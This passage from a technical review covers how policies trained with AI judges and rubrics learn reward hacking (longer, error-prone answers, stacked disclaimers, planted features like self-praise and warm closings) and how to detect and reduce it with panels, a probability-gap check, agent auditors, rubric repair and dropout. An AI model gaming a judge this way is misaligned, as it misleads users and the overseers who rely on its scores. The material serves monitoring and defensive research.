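The panel consists of AI models, so its decisions also need checking. Mahmoud and colleagues compared its members with medical and science experts on about 3,200 decisions in each field. The members' macro F1 scores ranged from 0.794 to 0.813. GPT-OSS-120B scored 0.802 in medicine and 0.801 in science, while GPT-4o-mini scored 0.763 and 0.745.

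By this measure, the panel was no more accurate than the strong judge it was supposed to check. When the panel rejects credit that GPT-OSS-120B gave, the panel may be wrong, so part of the exploitation rate in those runs may come from the panel's errors. The evidence against GPT-4o-mini is stronger because it also agreed less with the experts.

The researchers call their exploitation rates a lower bound, since a credit doesn't count as exploited if even one panel member agrees with it. This safeguard is strong only if the three models make different mistakes, and each of them agreed with the other two on 95% to 97% of criteria. Requiring all three to agree also brought the panel no closer to the experts than its best single member. The experts had graded answers by older GPT-4 models, with different rubrics, so the comparison doesn't show how well the panel grades a policy that has learned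 to exploit a judge.

### Exploiting a rubric that the judge applies correctly

A better judge can't help if the rubric leaves out something important. To test for this, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical policy trained with the strong judge with the original model on 500 questions. The panel of three models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of the questions when grading with the rubrics, but preferred the original's on 78.4% when judging without them.

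Without the rubrics, the panel rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities:

| Quality | Original model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The policy had learned to write answers nearly three times as long, which covered more of the subject but contained more mistakes. Training with the weak judge was even worse, lowering the overall rating about twice as much in medicine.

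The researchers suggest that the rubrics caused this because they mostly reward an answer for including things. When a language model sorted 12,956 criteria, 90.2% of the weight rewarded the presence of a fact, disclaimer or style feature, and only 8.6% rewarded avoiding errors or unwanted content. Listing every way an answer could mislead is much harder than listing the facts it should contain. Answers met 27.6% of the "include this" criteria before training and 42.5% after, while the share of "avoid this" criteria they met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest rise was for safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%.

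This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is correlational. When answers to a question met more of the "include this" criteria, they also tended to be longer and contain more false claims. The proportion of claims that were false didn't change, so the answers seem to have gained errors mainly by making more claims. Training a policy on rubrics with a different balance would test the explanation directly, but the researchers didn't do this.

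The judges without rubrics were told to rate conciseness and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer, which may also account for some of the result. These instructions are reasonable for medical advice, but they make the comparison between judging with and without a rubric less neutral than it sounds. On HealthBench, whose rubrics give 22.5% of their weight to things an answer should avoid, the overall rating fell by only 0.24 points. That fits the explanation, though HealthBench also has different questions, and the answers there grew less.

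### A warning sign from the policy's own probabilities

Panels are expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a check that needs no judge. This check, the self-internalization gap, compares the policy's normal behaviour with its behaviour when it is given the rubric.

The developer first puts the rubric in the policy's instructions and has it write ten answers to each of 300 test questions. The policy then assigns a probability to every token in those answers twice, once with the rubric in view and once with only the question. The developer takes the average log-probability per token in each case and subtracts:

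$$\Delta = \ell_{\text{question only}} - \ell_{\text{question and rubric}}$$

Suppose the averages are −0.80 with only the question and −0.50 with the rubric. The gap is −0.30, so a typical token is about 26% less likely without the rubric. If later training raises the question-only average to −0.65 and leaves the other unchanged, the gap shrinks to −0.15. The policy has become more likely to write, from the question alone, the kind of answer it would write if given the rubric. If the gap stops shrinking while the reward still rises, the policy is probably getting the extra reward some other way.

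This works only if the answers written with the rubric are good, and they were. In medicine, the panel gave the untrained policy a score of 75% when the policy could see the rubric. Without the rubric, the policy's best score after training with the weak judge was about half that. The score with the rubric stayed between 75% and 83% throughout training.

The gap correlated strongly with the panel's score, at 0.91 to 0.97 in the four main runs. In every run, it came closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel's peak. The training judge's score was highest at or near the end of training, so it gave no reason to stop earlier.

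Any two curves that rise quickly and then flatten will correlate strongly, so these correlations are weaker evidence than they look. A more practical test is how much quality a developer would lose by using the gap to choose when to stop training. In the medical runs with the weak judge, stopping this way would have left the panel's score at most 0.13 percentage points below its peak, compared with 0.45 to 1.81 points for stopping when the training judge's score was highest. Both losses are small, so the main benefit of using the gap here would have been to save computing time.

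The gap also can't detect exploitation of the rubric itself, because it uses an answer written to satisfy the rubric as its standard. In the medical run with the strong judge, the gap kept improving to the end, even though the judges without rubrics preferred the original model.

### Planting a known flaw in the judge

In ordinary training, nobody knows exactly when exploitation begins, so it is hard to say whether a detector noticed it in time. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, get around this by adding a flaw of their own. They treat the judge's score *s* as a sum:

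$$s = q + b + \varepsilon$$

Here *q* is the true quality of the answer, *b* is the effect of the judge's biases and *ε* is random noise. A developer normally sees only *s*. The model is exploiting the judge when the average *b* rises during training while the average *q* stays flat or falls.

One judge graded each answer with the rubric, and the researchers used this score in place of *q*. A second judge looked for a particular feature and added 0.5 to the reward if it was present. The features were certain words, a warm closing phrase, praise for the answer itself, and a fixed format. The researchers then trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on either HealthBench or a set of general instructions, rewarding one of these features at a time.

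The policy exploited the flaw in six of the eight combinations. It never learned to use the warm closing on the general instructions or the fixed format on HealthBench, probably because it rarely wrote them there at the start of training. The damage varied. The original model scored 42.8% on HealthBench. It scored 47.4% after training without a planted flaw and 36.1% after training with the bonus for self-praise.

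The researchers dated the start of exploitation to the step at which the reward had pulled clearly ahead of the rubric score and the feature had become common among the highest-scoring answers. They tried 12 combinations of thresholds and used the most frequent result. Exploitation began as early as step 68 and as late as step 478.

The researchers then gave an AI agent the questions, answers, rubrics and total rewards from each run, but not the separate scores or any hint about the flaw. The agent could compare answers from different steps and write programs to count recurring features. Its best version found exploitation in all six runs and dated the start to within 20 steps on average. Its largest error was 82 steps, in a run where the policy adopted the fixed format gradually. A simpler monitor read the policy's reasoning and answers at 16 points in each run and judged each point separately.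 It missed exploitation in three of the six runs. Giving it the rewards as well didn't help, which suggests that comparing answers over time matters most.

This is a promising result for a check that costs about five cents per run. But developers want a warning during training, and the agent examined each run only after it had finished, when the exploitation was most obvious. All six runs contained exploitation, so the test doesn't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm. The planted flaws were also easy to recognize in the text, unlike a false belief about one drug.

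Wang and colleagues base their advice for human auditors on the agent's successes and failures. In one trial during development, an agent that compared only the first and last steps recognized the exploitation but dated it to step 631 instead of about step 116. They advise auditors instead to find a suspicious feature in late answers, count how often it occurs at several earlier steps, and then read closely around the point where it begins to spread.

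### A monitoring routine

A developer can combine these checks into a routine that runs alongside training. It needs about 300 questions that the policy never trains on, and the original policy's answers to them as a baseline. A separate set of questions should stay unused until the final test, because repeatedly choosing the version of the policy that scores best on the same 300 questions will inflate its score on them.

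| What to measure | How often | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Scores from the training judge and the panel on the same answers | Every 20 to 25 steps | The judge's score rises while the panel's stalls or falls |
| Exploitation rate | Every 20 to 25 steps | It climbs over several checks |
| Self-internalization gap | Every 20 to 25 steps | It stops shrinking |
| Length and recurring phrases in high-scoring answers | Every 20 to 25 steps | Answers grow longer or begin to share a template |
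| Comparison with the original policy's answers, without a rubric | About every 100 steps | Judges increasingly prefer the original |
| Experts' grades for a sample of newly credited criteria | About every 100 steps, and before release | Experts reject more of the credits than before |

The shorter interval comes from the studies by Yang and colleagues and Mahmoud and colleagues. The longer one is a compromise to limit cost, since no study has tested how often experts need to check. The panel is affordable because it grades only a sample. In the medical runs, the training judge graded about a million answers, while a panel of three models that each grade 300 answers at 20 checks produces 18,000 grades. Even if each panel grade costs 20 times as much, the panel adds about a third to the cost of grading.

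The developer should also choose a stopping rule before training starts, because a rising reward can make it harder to decide to stop. One simple rule is to stop if the panel's score has improved by less than one percentage point in 100 steps while the training judge's score has kept rising. The developer then goes back to the version that the panel scored highest. In the medical run with the weak judge, applying this rule to the panel's scores every 50 steps would have ended training at step 350 and gone back to about step 250. In science, it would have ended training at step 300. The one-point margin is only an example. It should be larger than the chance variation in the score, which the developer can estimate by sampling and grading the same policy's answers several times.

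This rule can miss exploitation of the rubric, because the panel uses the same rubric as the training judge. If judges that don't use the rubric begin to rate the original policy's answers above the trained policy's, the developer should pause training, even if every rubric score is still rising. Experts can then compare some of the answers without knowing which policy wrote them. If the experts also prefer the original policy's answers, the developer should revise the rubric before resuming training.

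Experts are also the only check on mistakes that the training judge and the panel share. They should review both credits that the panel accepted and credits it rejected, without seeing either verdict. If they regularly reject credits that the panel accepted, the policy may be exploiting a weakness common to all the judges, and a rising panel score is no reason to continue training. If they side with the training judge against the panel, the developer should replace the panel before blaming the policy.

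## Reducing exploitation of the judge

Stopping training in time saves the best policy so far, but it doesn't remove the flaw the policy was exploiting. To train further, a developer has to change the rubric, the way the judge's decisions become a reward, or the judge. A stronger training judge made a large difference in the medical and science runs by Mahmoud and colleagues. Most of the other remedies cost less, and some address flaws that a stronger judge would not.

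### Repairing the rubric

Most rubrics reward answers for including things, so one remedy is to add criteria for what an answer must not contain. In the warfarin example, suppose one reply meets all four criteria but wrongly claims that alcohol has no effect on warfarin, while another makes no false claims but omits the optional point about the stomach. They score 1.00 and 0.90. If an expert adds a criterion with a weight of 0.9 for avoiding false claims about alcohol, the total weight rises to 3.8 and the scores become 2.9/3.8 = 0.76 and 3.5/3.8 = 0.92.

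However, the expert has to foresee the mistake. A broad criterion such as "makes no false claims" avoids this problem, but it requires the judge to know which claims are false, and a rubric is supposed to make up for what the judge doesn't know. RIFL, an existing method, adds a fixed set of negative criteria for known failures, but Yang and colleagues point out in *Rubric Dropout* that this requires extra writing.

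There is little evidence so far that negative criteria help in expert fields. Gunjal and colleagues saw no change when they removed the negative criteria, called pitfalls, from their medical rubrics. In *JudgmentBench*, GPT-5.4 deducted more from excellent legal work than from intermediate work. It is probably safer to start with mistakes that experts have found in the policy's answers than with a long list of imagined ones.

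*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes RubricArmor, a system that automatically looks for gaps in the rubric before training starts. An attacker model writes an answer meant to pass every criterion while failing the task. The verifier, the model that applies the rubric, must give the answer full marks, and a quality judge that doesn't see the rubric must confirm that the defect is real and serious. A repair model then revises the rubric. The system accepts the revision only if the bad answer now fails at least one criterion and a reviewer model finds that the revision keeps the other valid criteria.

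In one of the paper's examples, an answer correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia, and the original rubric checks only the name. In the warfarin case, an attacker could recommend paracetamol as the safer painkiller but suggest 8 g a day, twice the usual maximum. The reply would get full marks until the repair model added a criterion for the dose.

The loop runs for at most seven rounds and stops early if three rounds in a row produce no accepted revision. The rubrics hardly grow. On one benchmark, the average number of criteria rose from 4.36 to 4.66, so the improvement came mostly from better criteria.

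In pairs where one answer was known to be better, RubricArmor's rubrics identified the better answer 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote directly. Accuracy was 71.7% when the attacker described possible defects without writing an answer that contained them. Asking a model to criticize its own rubric is therefore a poor substitute for the full procedure.

The researchers then trained three small policies on 2,000 general chat queries and tested them on HealthBench Hard, an outside benchmark. The 7-billion-parameter policy's score rose from 28.9% to 32.2%, compared with 29.6% when it was trained on directly written rubrics. On the accuracy criteria alone, its score rose from 21.4% to 23.8%, and two rival methods did slightly better. GPT-4.1-mini judged responses during training and GPT-4.1 graded the tests, so some of the gain may reflect preferences that these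 related models share.

RubricArmor also depends heavily on one model's knowledge, because the same model serves as attacker, quality judge, repairer and reviewer. If that model has learned the wrong dose for a drug, it won't recognize that dose as a defect in a rubric, and it may even "repair" a criterion that has the correct one. In medicine or law, an expert could act as the quality judge, checking a few proposed defects instead of writing whole rubrics.

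Once a policy has improved enough that all its answers meet the basic criteria, the rubric can no longer rank them. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by comparing varied, high-quality answers and refining the criteria until they separate the best answers from the good ones.

This was the strongest rival in the RubricArmor tests, choosing the better answer 74.0% of the time. It also raised the 7-billion-parameter policy's win rate on general instructions from 27.7% to 40.0%, but only from 28.9% to 31.9% after an adjustment for length. RubricArmor's win rate was 39.6% before the adjustment and 33.6% after it. Much of the unadjusted gain with both methods apparently came from longer answers.

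Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) instead revise rubrics during training, in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*. Their method compares the policy's answers with reference responses and turns the differences into new criteria. If the policy started ending every answer with a page of disclaimers, for example, a new criterion could penalize that. This can catch tricks that nobody foresaw, but only after the policy has begun to use them, and it adds comparisons and rubric writing to the training loop. A score at step 400 may also rest on different criteria from one at step 100, so rewards aren't comparable over time and developers need a fixed rubric for testing.

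### Changing how the reward is calculated

A rubric that stays the same gives the policy a fixed target. *Rubric Dropout* describes a simple way to move it. At each training step, the method removes a random share of each rubric's criteria, usually 30% or 50%, but always keeps at least three. With $m_k$ equal to 1 for a criterion that stays and 0 for one that goes, the reward becomes

$$\tilde{r} = \frac{\sum_k m_k\, w_k\, c_k}{\sum_k m_k\, w_k}$$

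The method drops the same criteria for every answer to a question, so GRPO still compares the answers fairly. The judge grades the full rubric as before, so the method needs no extra judge calls.

Suppose an answer beats its group's average by 1.0 point because of a single criterion. If the method drops each criterion half the time, the answer keeps its full lead at half the steps and has none at the others. An answer whose 1.0-point lead comes from ten criteria, at 0.1 points each, keeps roughly half of it at most steps. Both leads average 0.5, but the standard deviation is 0.5 with one criterion and only 0.16 with ten. A trick that satisfies one criterion is therefore rewarded less consistently than a broad improvement. Yang and colleagues offer this as intuition and don't claim to have shown that it caused their results.

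The study measures exploitation by the gap between the training judge's score and a stronger judge's score, and by the overclaim fraction, which is the share of all criteria that the training judge credits and the stronger judge rejects. At step 600 of the ordinary medical run, the training judge, GPT-4o-mini, credited 87.7% of the criteria on HealthBench Hard, while the stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, credited 48.7%, a gap of 39.0 points. The overclaim fraction was 41.5%. The gap is smaller because it subtracts the 2.5% of criteria that only Claude credited.

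The table shows what dropping about half of the criteria did for the 8-billion-parameter policy. The late averages cover steps 400 to 600.

| Field and method | Best score from the stronger judge | Late average | Late overclaim fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, full rubric | 31.2% | 28.2% | 40.4% |
| Medicine, dropout | 31.5% | 30.1% | 37.2% |
| Science, full rubric | 67.5% | 50.4% | 37.3% |
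| Science, dropout | 69.8% | 57.4% | 29.5% |

Dropout slows the decline but doesn't prevent it. Stopping the ordinary science run at its best point would have given 67.5%, ten points above the late average with dropout. Dropout is more useful for limiting the damage from stopping late than for replacing monitoring.

The science gains are fairly convincing, because dropout beat the full rubric by 2.1 to 7.0 points at every model size and at both dropout rates. The medical gains could be due to chance. With a 4-billion-parameter policy, the paper reports a rise from 23.2% to 26.2%, but a second run with the same settings reached only 23.1%. Nearly all the other settings were run only once. Dropping 60% of the criteria did slightly worse than dropping none, perhaps because too few remained to describe a good answer.

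Repeated criteria also weaken the method. One medical rubric, about an elbow injury in young children, has three criteria on how uncommon the injury becomes after age five. If each has an independent 50% chance of removal, all three disappear at only one step in eight, and a phrase that satisfies them still earns credit at the other seven. A variant called block dropout groups criteria with similar wording and removes them together. It outscored ordinary dropout by 0.8 to 2.8 points in six comparisons. But the 2.8-point result comes from one of two pairs of runs, and in the other pair block dropout scored 25.1% against 26.2% for ordinary dropout.

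Developers can also penalize length directly, which is a simple remedy for a very common form of exploitation. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Judging the Judges* when training a 4-billion-parameter medical model with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The average answer shrank from 3,869 characters to 1,815, and the score on 1,000 HealthBench conversations rose from 29.6% to 31.4%. However, the test cut answers off at about 1,000 tokens, which may have favoured the shorter ones.

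*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) leaves less for the judge to decide by using a program to check every criterion that has a definite value. A language model copies the value from the policy's answer, and the program compares it with the correct one. The model isn't given the correct value, so it can't copy that value by mistake when the answer doesn't contain it. In the bicarbonate case, the model would extract "780 mEq" from the dangerous answer, and the program would reject it. An AI judge still handles criteria that require interpretation.

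Yu and colleagues also prevent minor merits from making up for a major failure. An answer gets no reward if it fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two or more. Under this rule, the reply that calls ibuprofen safe gets 0 instead of 0.66, so it no longer ties with the safe but incomplete reply. However, a good answer now loses its whole reward if the judge wrongly fails it on one essential criterion. On a hard question, every answer may fail, and the policy then learns nothing from the group.

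One test of the grading model used 1,000 ordinary answers and 1,000 deliberately faulty ones written to fool it. On the faulty answers, the false-positive rate was 18.0% with the safeguards, 21.2% without the program and 22.4% when the model could see the correct values. Accuracy on ordinary answers stayed between 94.6% and 95.3% in all three setups, so a normal audit would have missed the difference.

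The gains in training were small. The best policy averaged 78.2% over 15 image benchmarks, including charts, documents and mathematical diagrams, compared with 77.4% for a policy trained on the same data with ordinary verifiable rewards. In medicine, this method would suit doses, dates and lab values, but not the quality of an explanation.

If the judge's error rates are known, a developer can also correct the reward for them. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, replace each reward *r* of 1 or 0 with

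$$\hat{r} = \frac{r - a}{1 - a - b}$$

where *a* is the false-positive rate and *b* the false-negative rate. With the rates from the earlier audit, 20% and 8.3%, a credited answer gets 1.12 and a rejected one −0.28. Right answers then average 1 and wrong ones 0, as they would with a perfect judge. Standard GRPO would cancel this correction, because subtracting one constant from every reward and dividing by another leaves the advantages unchanged. The researchers therefore use the corrected values in place of the advantages.

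Their other correction needs only the false-negative rate, *b*. It gives credited answers a weight of *b* and rejected ones a weight of *b* − 1, here 0.083 and −0.917. Right answers then have an average weight of zero, while wrong ones have a negative average weight and become less likely.

Cai and colleagues estimate *b* during training by having a small language model re-examine a random sample of the answers that a rule-based checker has rejected. Suppose the checker accepts 60 answers and rejects 40, and the model re-examines 10 of the 40 and overturns 2. That suggests about 8 of the 40 were wrongly rejected, so *b* is about 8/(60 + 8), or 12%. In mathematics, both corrections beat uncorrected training and came close to training with correct rewards.

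The appeals method treats every accepted answer as right. That is reasonable for a strict program, which might reject 12/36 because the answer key has 1/3, but not for an AI judge that is too lenient. A developer with a lenient judge would need to recheck the accepted answers instead. The corrections also assume that errors are random. Once a policy learns to get wrong answers accepted, error rates measured earlier no longer apply.

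### Using more than one judge

A trick that fools one judge may not fool another, so developers can combine the scores of several. Liu and colleagues found that a plain average is not enough. On the English part of HealthBench, a policy trained with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as the only judge scored 29.6%, and one trained with only DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 33.8%. A policy trained on the average of the two judges' ratings scored 30.7%, lower than the policy trained with DeepSeek-V3.1 alone.

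The researchers therefore made two changes. The first gives more weight to the more certain judge. Each judge rates an answer from 1 to 5, and the spread of its probabilities across the five ratings shows how certain it is. Suppose one judge gives a 90% probability to a rating of 4 and 10% to a 5, while the other is split evenly between 2 and 4. Their expected ratings are 4.1 and 3.0, with variances of 0.09 and 1. Weighting each expected rating by 1/(1 + variance) gives weights of 0.92 and 0.50 and a combined rating of 3.71, compared with a plain average of 3.55.

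The other change removes answers on which the judges strongly disagree. In medicine, the limit on disagreement was 30% of the scale, or 1.2 points. If the judges differ by more than that, the answer gets the average reward of the remaining answers in its group, which makes its advantage zero. The two judges in the example differ by 1.1 points, so that answer stays.

The table compares the trained policies under two graders. GPT-4o-mini was also one of the training judges, while GLM-5.3-Flash had no part in training.

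| Source of the reward | Graded by GPT-4o-mini | Graded by GLM-5.3-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 33.9% | 30.8% |
| DeepSeek alone | 33.8% | 33.2% |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, plain average, disagreements removed | 34.7% | 32.2% |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, weighted by certainty, disagreements removed | 36.4% | 35.5% |

The last method stays ahead under the independent grader, which is good evidence that it didn't just learn to get high scores from GPT-4o-mini. The other pair of judges scores lower than DeepSeek alone, so adding a judge doesn't reliably help. In science, training with the best pair reached 41.2% on GPQA-Diamond, versus 40.6% with the best single judge, but the difference was not statistically significant over five training runs.

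The medical result is also sensitive to the exact limit. On validation questions, the policy scored 36.5% with the limit at 30% of the scale but only 23.5% with it at 25%, below the 33.1% it scored without a limit. Such a large difference between neighbouring settings suggests that chance variation between training runs may play a part. The reported confidence intervals for HealthBench don't cover that variation.

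Judging 6,400 answers with the best pair of judges cost a modest $4.46, of which GPT-4o-mini's share was $0.99. Using the larger GPT-4o cost $18.42, and the policy trained with it as judge scored only 33.5%.

Much of the disagreement came from one lenient judge, GPT-4o-mini. In four further runs that paired it with a newer DeepSeek model, the filter removed about a quarter of the answers, and GPT-4o-mini had given the higher rating to 99.6% of them. For one of these answers, the rubric required a statement that nobody should override a child's refusal to donate bone marrow. The answer argued the opposite, but GPT-4o-mini rated it 4.99, while DeepSeek rated it 1.96. The policy gets neither a reward nor a penalty for a removed answer. Liu and colleagues warn that the filter could discard cases in which one judge correctly spots a safety problem.

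### Why nine judges can count as two

The filter can't catch mistakes that both judges make, because they then agree. Shared mistakes are also why the nine leading judges in the study that Gupta and Joshi cite were worth only about two independent votes. The usual formula for the effective number of votes is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

where *n* is the number of judges and *ρ* the average correlation between two judges' errors. If *ρ* is 0, nine judges count as nine. A correlation of about 0.44 reduces them to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.44), or two. At that correlation, two judges are worth 1.4 votes and three are worth 1.6, and no number of judges would be worth more than 2.3.

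Correlated errors limit how much a majority vote can improve the reward. Suppose each of nine judges wrongly credits 20% of unmet criteria. If their errors were independent, five or more would make the same mistake on only 2% of those criteria. Now suppose all nine give the same verdict on 44% of the criteria and judge the rest independently, which also produces a correlation of 0.44. The majority is then wrong on 0.44 × 20% + 0.56 × 2%, or about 10%, of unmet criteria. Using nine judges therefore halves the error rate of a single judge but takes nine times as many calls.

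A developer can measure how much two judges' errors overlap by having experts grade a sample and counting how often both judges make the same mistake. A slightly less accurate second judge that makes different mistakes can be more useful than a more accurate one that repeats the first judge's errors.

### Where to start on a limited budget

Only some of these remedies have been through training in an expert field, and AI judges produced most of the results.

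| Remedy | Training data | How researchers measured the trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| RubricArmor and refinement for top answers | General chat | AI judges, including on medical questions |
| Rubric dropout | Medicine and science | A stronger AI judge |
| Length penalty | Medicine | An AI judge |
| Program checks and essential criteria | Images | Mostly known answers, with an AI judge for open-ended questions |
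| Correction for error rates, with appeals | Mathematics | Known answers |
| Two judges with a disagreement filter | Medicine and science | AI judges in medicine, known answers in science |

Physicians did not grade the trained policy's answers for any of the medical results. These studies also did not test rubric repair, dropout and a second judge against one another, so the following order is a judgment based on the available evidence.

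1. Use the best single training judge the budget allows, and keep a different judge for monitoring and early stopping.
2. Penalize excessive length, check numbers with a program, and withhold the reward from answers that fail an essential criterion. These changes add little to the cost of grading. Keep the essential criteria few and easy to judge, because errors on them are expensive.
3. Spend experts' time on the rubric. Have a model write bad answers that get full marks for a sample of questions, ask experts which defects are real, and add or repair criteria accordingly. Of all the steps here, this has the best chance of catching false beliefs that the AI models share.
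4. Drop 30% to 50% of the criteria at each step if training has to run for a long time. The method costs almost nothing, but its benefit in medicine is uncertain.
5. Add a second judge if experts have confirmed that it catches mistakes the first one misses. Test the disagreement limit on separate questions and repeat the training run before relying on the result.
6. Leave online rubric revision and correction for error rates until last. Revising rubrics during training makes progress harder to measure, and the correction works best for random errors, which are the least dangerous kind.

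## AI feedback compared with human expert feedback

Even with a repaired rubric and a second judge, the reward comes from AI models. A developer could pay people to judge the answers instead, but the result depends on who those people are. Most research comparing AI with human feedback used lay annotators, who can tell a good summary from a bad one. Those studies don't show how an AI judge compares with a cardiologist reading a treatment plan.

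### The comparison on everyday tasks

In an often-cited experiment run in 2023 and 2024, Lee and colleagues compared human and AI feedback on three tasks: summarizing Reddit posts, giving helpful replies in conversation, and giving harmless ones. For each task, they trained one reward model on existing human preferences and another on the preferences of PaLM 2 Large, a Google language model. They then used each reward model to train a copy of a much smaller PaLM 2 model. Three human raters ranked each set of resulting answers.

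| How often people preferred | Summaries | Helpful replies |
|---|---|---|
| AI feedback to the starting model | 71% | 63% |
| Human feedback to the starting model | 73% | 64% |
| AI feedback to human feedback | 50% | 52% |
| AI feedback to human feedback, adjusted for length | 47% | 50% |

None of the differences between AI and human feedback in the first three rows is statistically significant. On the third task, raters judged 88% of replies harmless after AI feedback, compared with 76% after human feedback and 64% for the starting model. Both kinds of feedback also made the summaries longer, which explains part of their lead over the starting model. Adjusting for length lowers the 71% and 73% to 59% and 61%.

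The policies trained with human and AI feedback did equally well, even though the reward model trained on human labels was more accurate. On held-out human preferences about summaries, it chose correctly 79.3% of the time, compared with 74.2% for the one trained on AI labels. For helpful replies, the figures were 76.0% and 67.8%. Lee and colleagues also compared two prompts for the labelling model. One produced the more accurate reward model, but 59% of the time people preferred the policy trained with the other prompt. A reward model's accuracy is therefore an unreliable guide to how good the resulting policy will be.

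In all three tasks, a rater can check a response against the text provided, such as a summary against the original post. This is often impossible in expert work, where rereading a patient's question won't show whether a drug dose is correct. Lee and colleagues argue that trained human experts should remain the gold standard in medicine and law. On a fourth dataset, they found that neither AI nor human feedback produced a meaningful improvement after they corrected for length.

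### Feedback or imitation

If a strong model can recognize a good answer, it can probably also write one, and the model being trained could simply copy it. This idea led to the most serious objection to AI feedback. In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) noticed that many open models first learned from answers by GPT-3.5 and then received feedback from GPT-4, a stronger model. The improvement might have come from using a stronger model, rather than from using it to give feedback.

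To test this, they fine-tuned several openly available models on GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of a set of general instructions, then used the rest for DPO with GPT-4's preferences. The feedback raised the win rate by more than 10 percentage points for nearly every model. But fine-tuning the same models on GPT-4's answers, with no feedback, did as well or better, and adding GPT-4's feedback after that brought little or no further gain. GPT-4 also graded the final tests, using the same prompt as for the training labels. That should have favoured the models trained on its feedback, which makes the result more convincing.

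A small simulation with 100 possible answers, ranked by quality, suggests a reason. The strong model's answers cluster around the 80th percentile and the weak model's around the 40th. Feedback can only be used to choose among the weak model's own answers, few of which are good, whereas imitation gives the weak model better answers to learn from straight away. Imitation can also take less computation, because a model has to read two answers to compare them, which may take more computation than writing one.

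Some results don't fit this explanation. In one of Lee and colleagues' experiments, the judge was the same model as the untrained policy, so there was no stronger model to imitate. People still preferred the trained policy's helpful replies to the original's 66% of the time. The counselling model that Zhang and colleagues trained on GPT-4o's preferences outdid GPT-4o. A model that only imitated GPT-4o would have won at most about half the comparisons. The counselling model wrote new replies in every round of training, which gave GPT-4o more good answers to choose from.

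The medical evidence is mixed. In the HealthBench experiments by Gunjal and colleagues, imitating experts' answers worked much worse than turning reference answers into rubrics. Sharma and colleagues would probably expect this, since they warn against applying their result to human feedback. People find it easier to judge a long, detailed answer than to write one, so the answers they write may be worse than the ones they would prefer to read. In the medical imaging study, however, imitating the panels' ratings worked nearly as well on new conditions as reinforcement learning with a reward for reasoning.

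A developer can find out whether training on an AI judge's grades is worthwhile for a particular project by fine-tuning a second copy of the policy on the judge's own answers. If training on the grades doesn't produce a better model than that copy, there is no reason to accept the risk that the policy will learn to exploit the judge's errors.

### Looking for the same test on expert work

The most useful experiment would train one copy of a policy on experts' judgments of its medical or legal answers and another copy on an AI model's judgments of the same answers. Other experts would then compare the two trained copies. Such experiments appear to be rare. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, still bases its claim that AI feedback can match human feedback on summarization and dialogue. Gunjal and colleagues compared physicians' rubrics with AI-written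 ones, but an AI judge applied both.

*JudgmentBench* has the data for a small version of this experiment, because GPT-5.4 judged the same legal tasks as the lawyers. Yang and colleagues did not train any models on these data, which include 1,530 comparisons by lawyers, far fewer than the tens of thousands of labels that RLHF typically uses.

The nearest substitute comes from teaching. In *Towards Reward Modeling for AI Tutors in Math Mistake Remediation*, Petukhova and Kochmar (2026) trained reward models to judge how a tutor responds to a student's mistake. Petukhova and Kochmar drew some of the training data from an existing benchmark in which people had rated tutors' replies on eight qualities, such as locating the mistake and giving guidance. They scored each reply with a weighted sum of its ratings and used the scores to form 2,979 preference pairs. They formed another 11,346 pairs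 by having Claude Sonnet 4 rewrite replies to make them better or worse in one specified way. They tested the models on 414 pairs in which people had chosen directly between the replies.

| Training data for the smallest reward model | Accuracy on people's choices |
|---|---|
| People's ratings | 0.68 |
| AI-generated pairs | 0.69 |
| Both sets in full | 0.69 |
| People's ratings plus AI-generated pairs about locating the mistake | 0.74 |

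Models trained on the AI-generated data did as well as those trained on the human ratings, and training on the right mixture of the two worked better than either alone. The mistakes of the models trained on a single source overlapped by only about 30%, so each source probably contained information that the other lacked. Asking a large model to choose directly worked less well. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro matched human choices on 58% to 66% of a slightly smaller set of pairs.

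The 0.74 is probably an overestimate, because Petukhova and Kochmar tried many mixtures and picked the best ones using the same 414 pairs. Other mixtures scored as low as 0.67. The margin of error on a test of this size is about 4 percentage points either way. The two larger reward models gained almost nothing from the best mixtures, reaching 0.68 to 0.70.

The AI-generated pairs also seem easier than real ones. Two annotators agreed with 97% and 92% of the labels in a sample, but a model trained on these pairs matched people's choices between real replies only 69% of the time.

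The real choices can be hard. In one example, a tutor asks for the value of 6 times 9 + 2, and the student answers 99. One reply explains that multiplication comes before addition. Another reads "Great try! What was your first step?" The explanation had the higher weighted rating, 4.55 to 3.30, but the annotators preferred the question because it made the student do the thinking.

An experienced teacher might side with either, but no teachers took part in the test. The four annotators had master's degrees or higher in language processing or computer science. The researchers also didn't use the reward model to train a tutor. The study is therefore good evidence that the two sources of data can complement each other, but weak evidence about whether AI feedback can replace a teacher's.

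### Consistency and coverage

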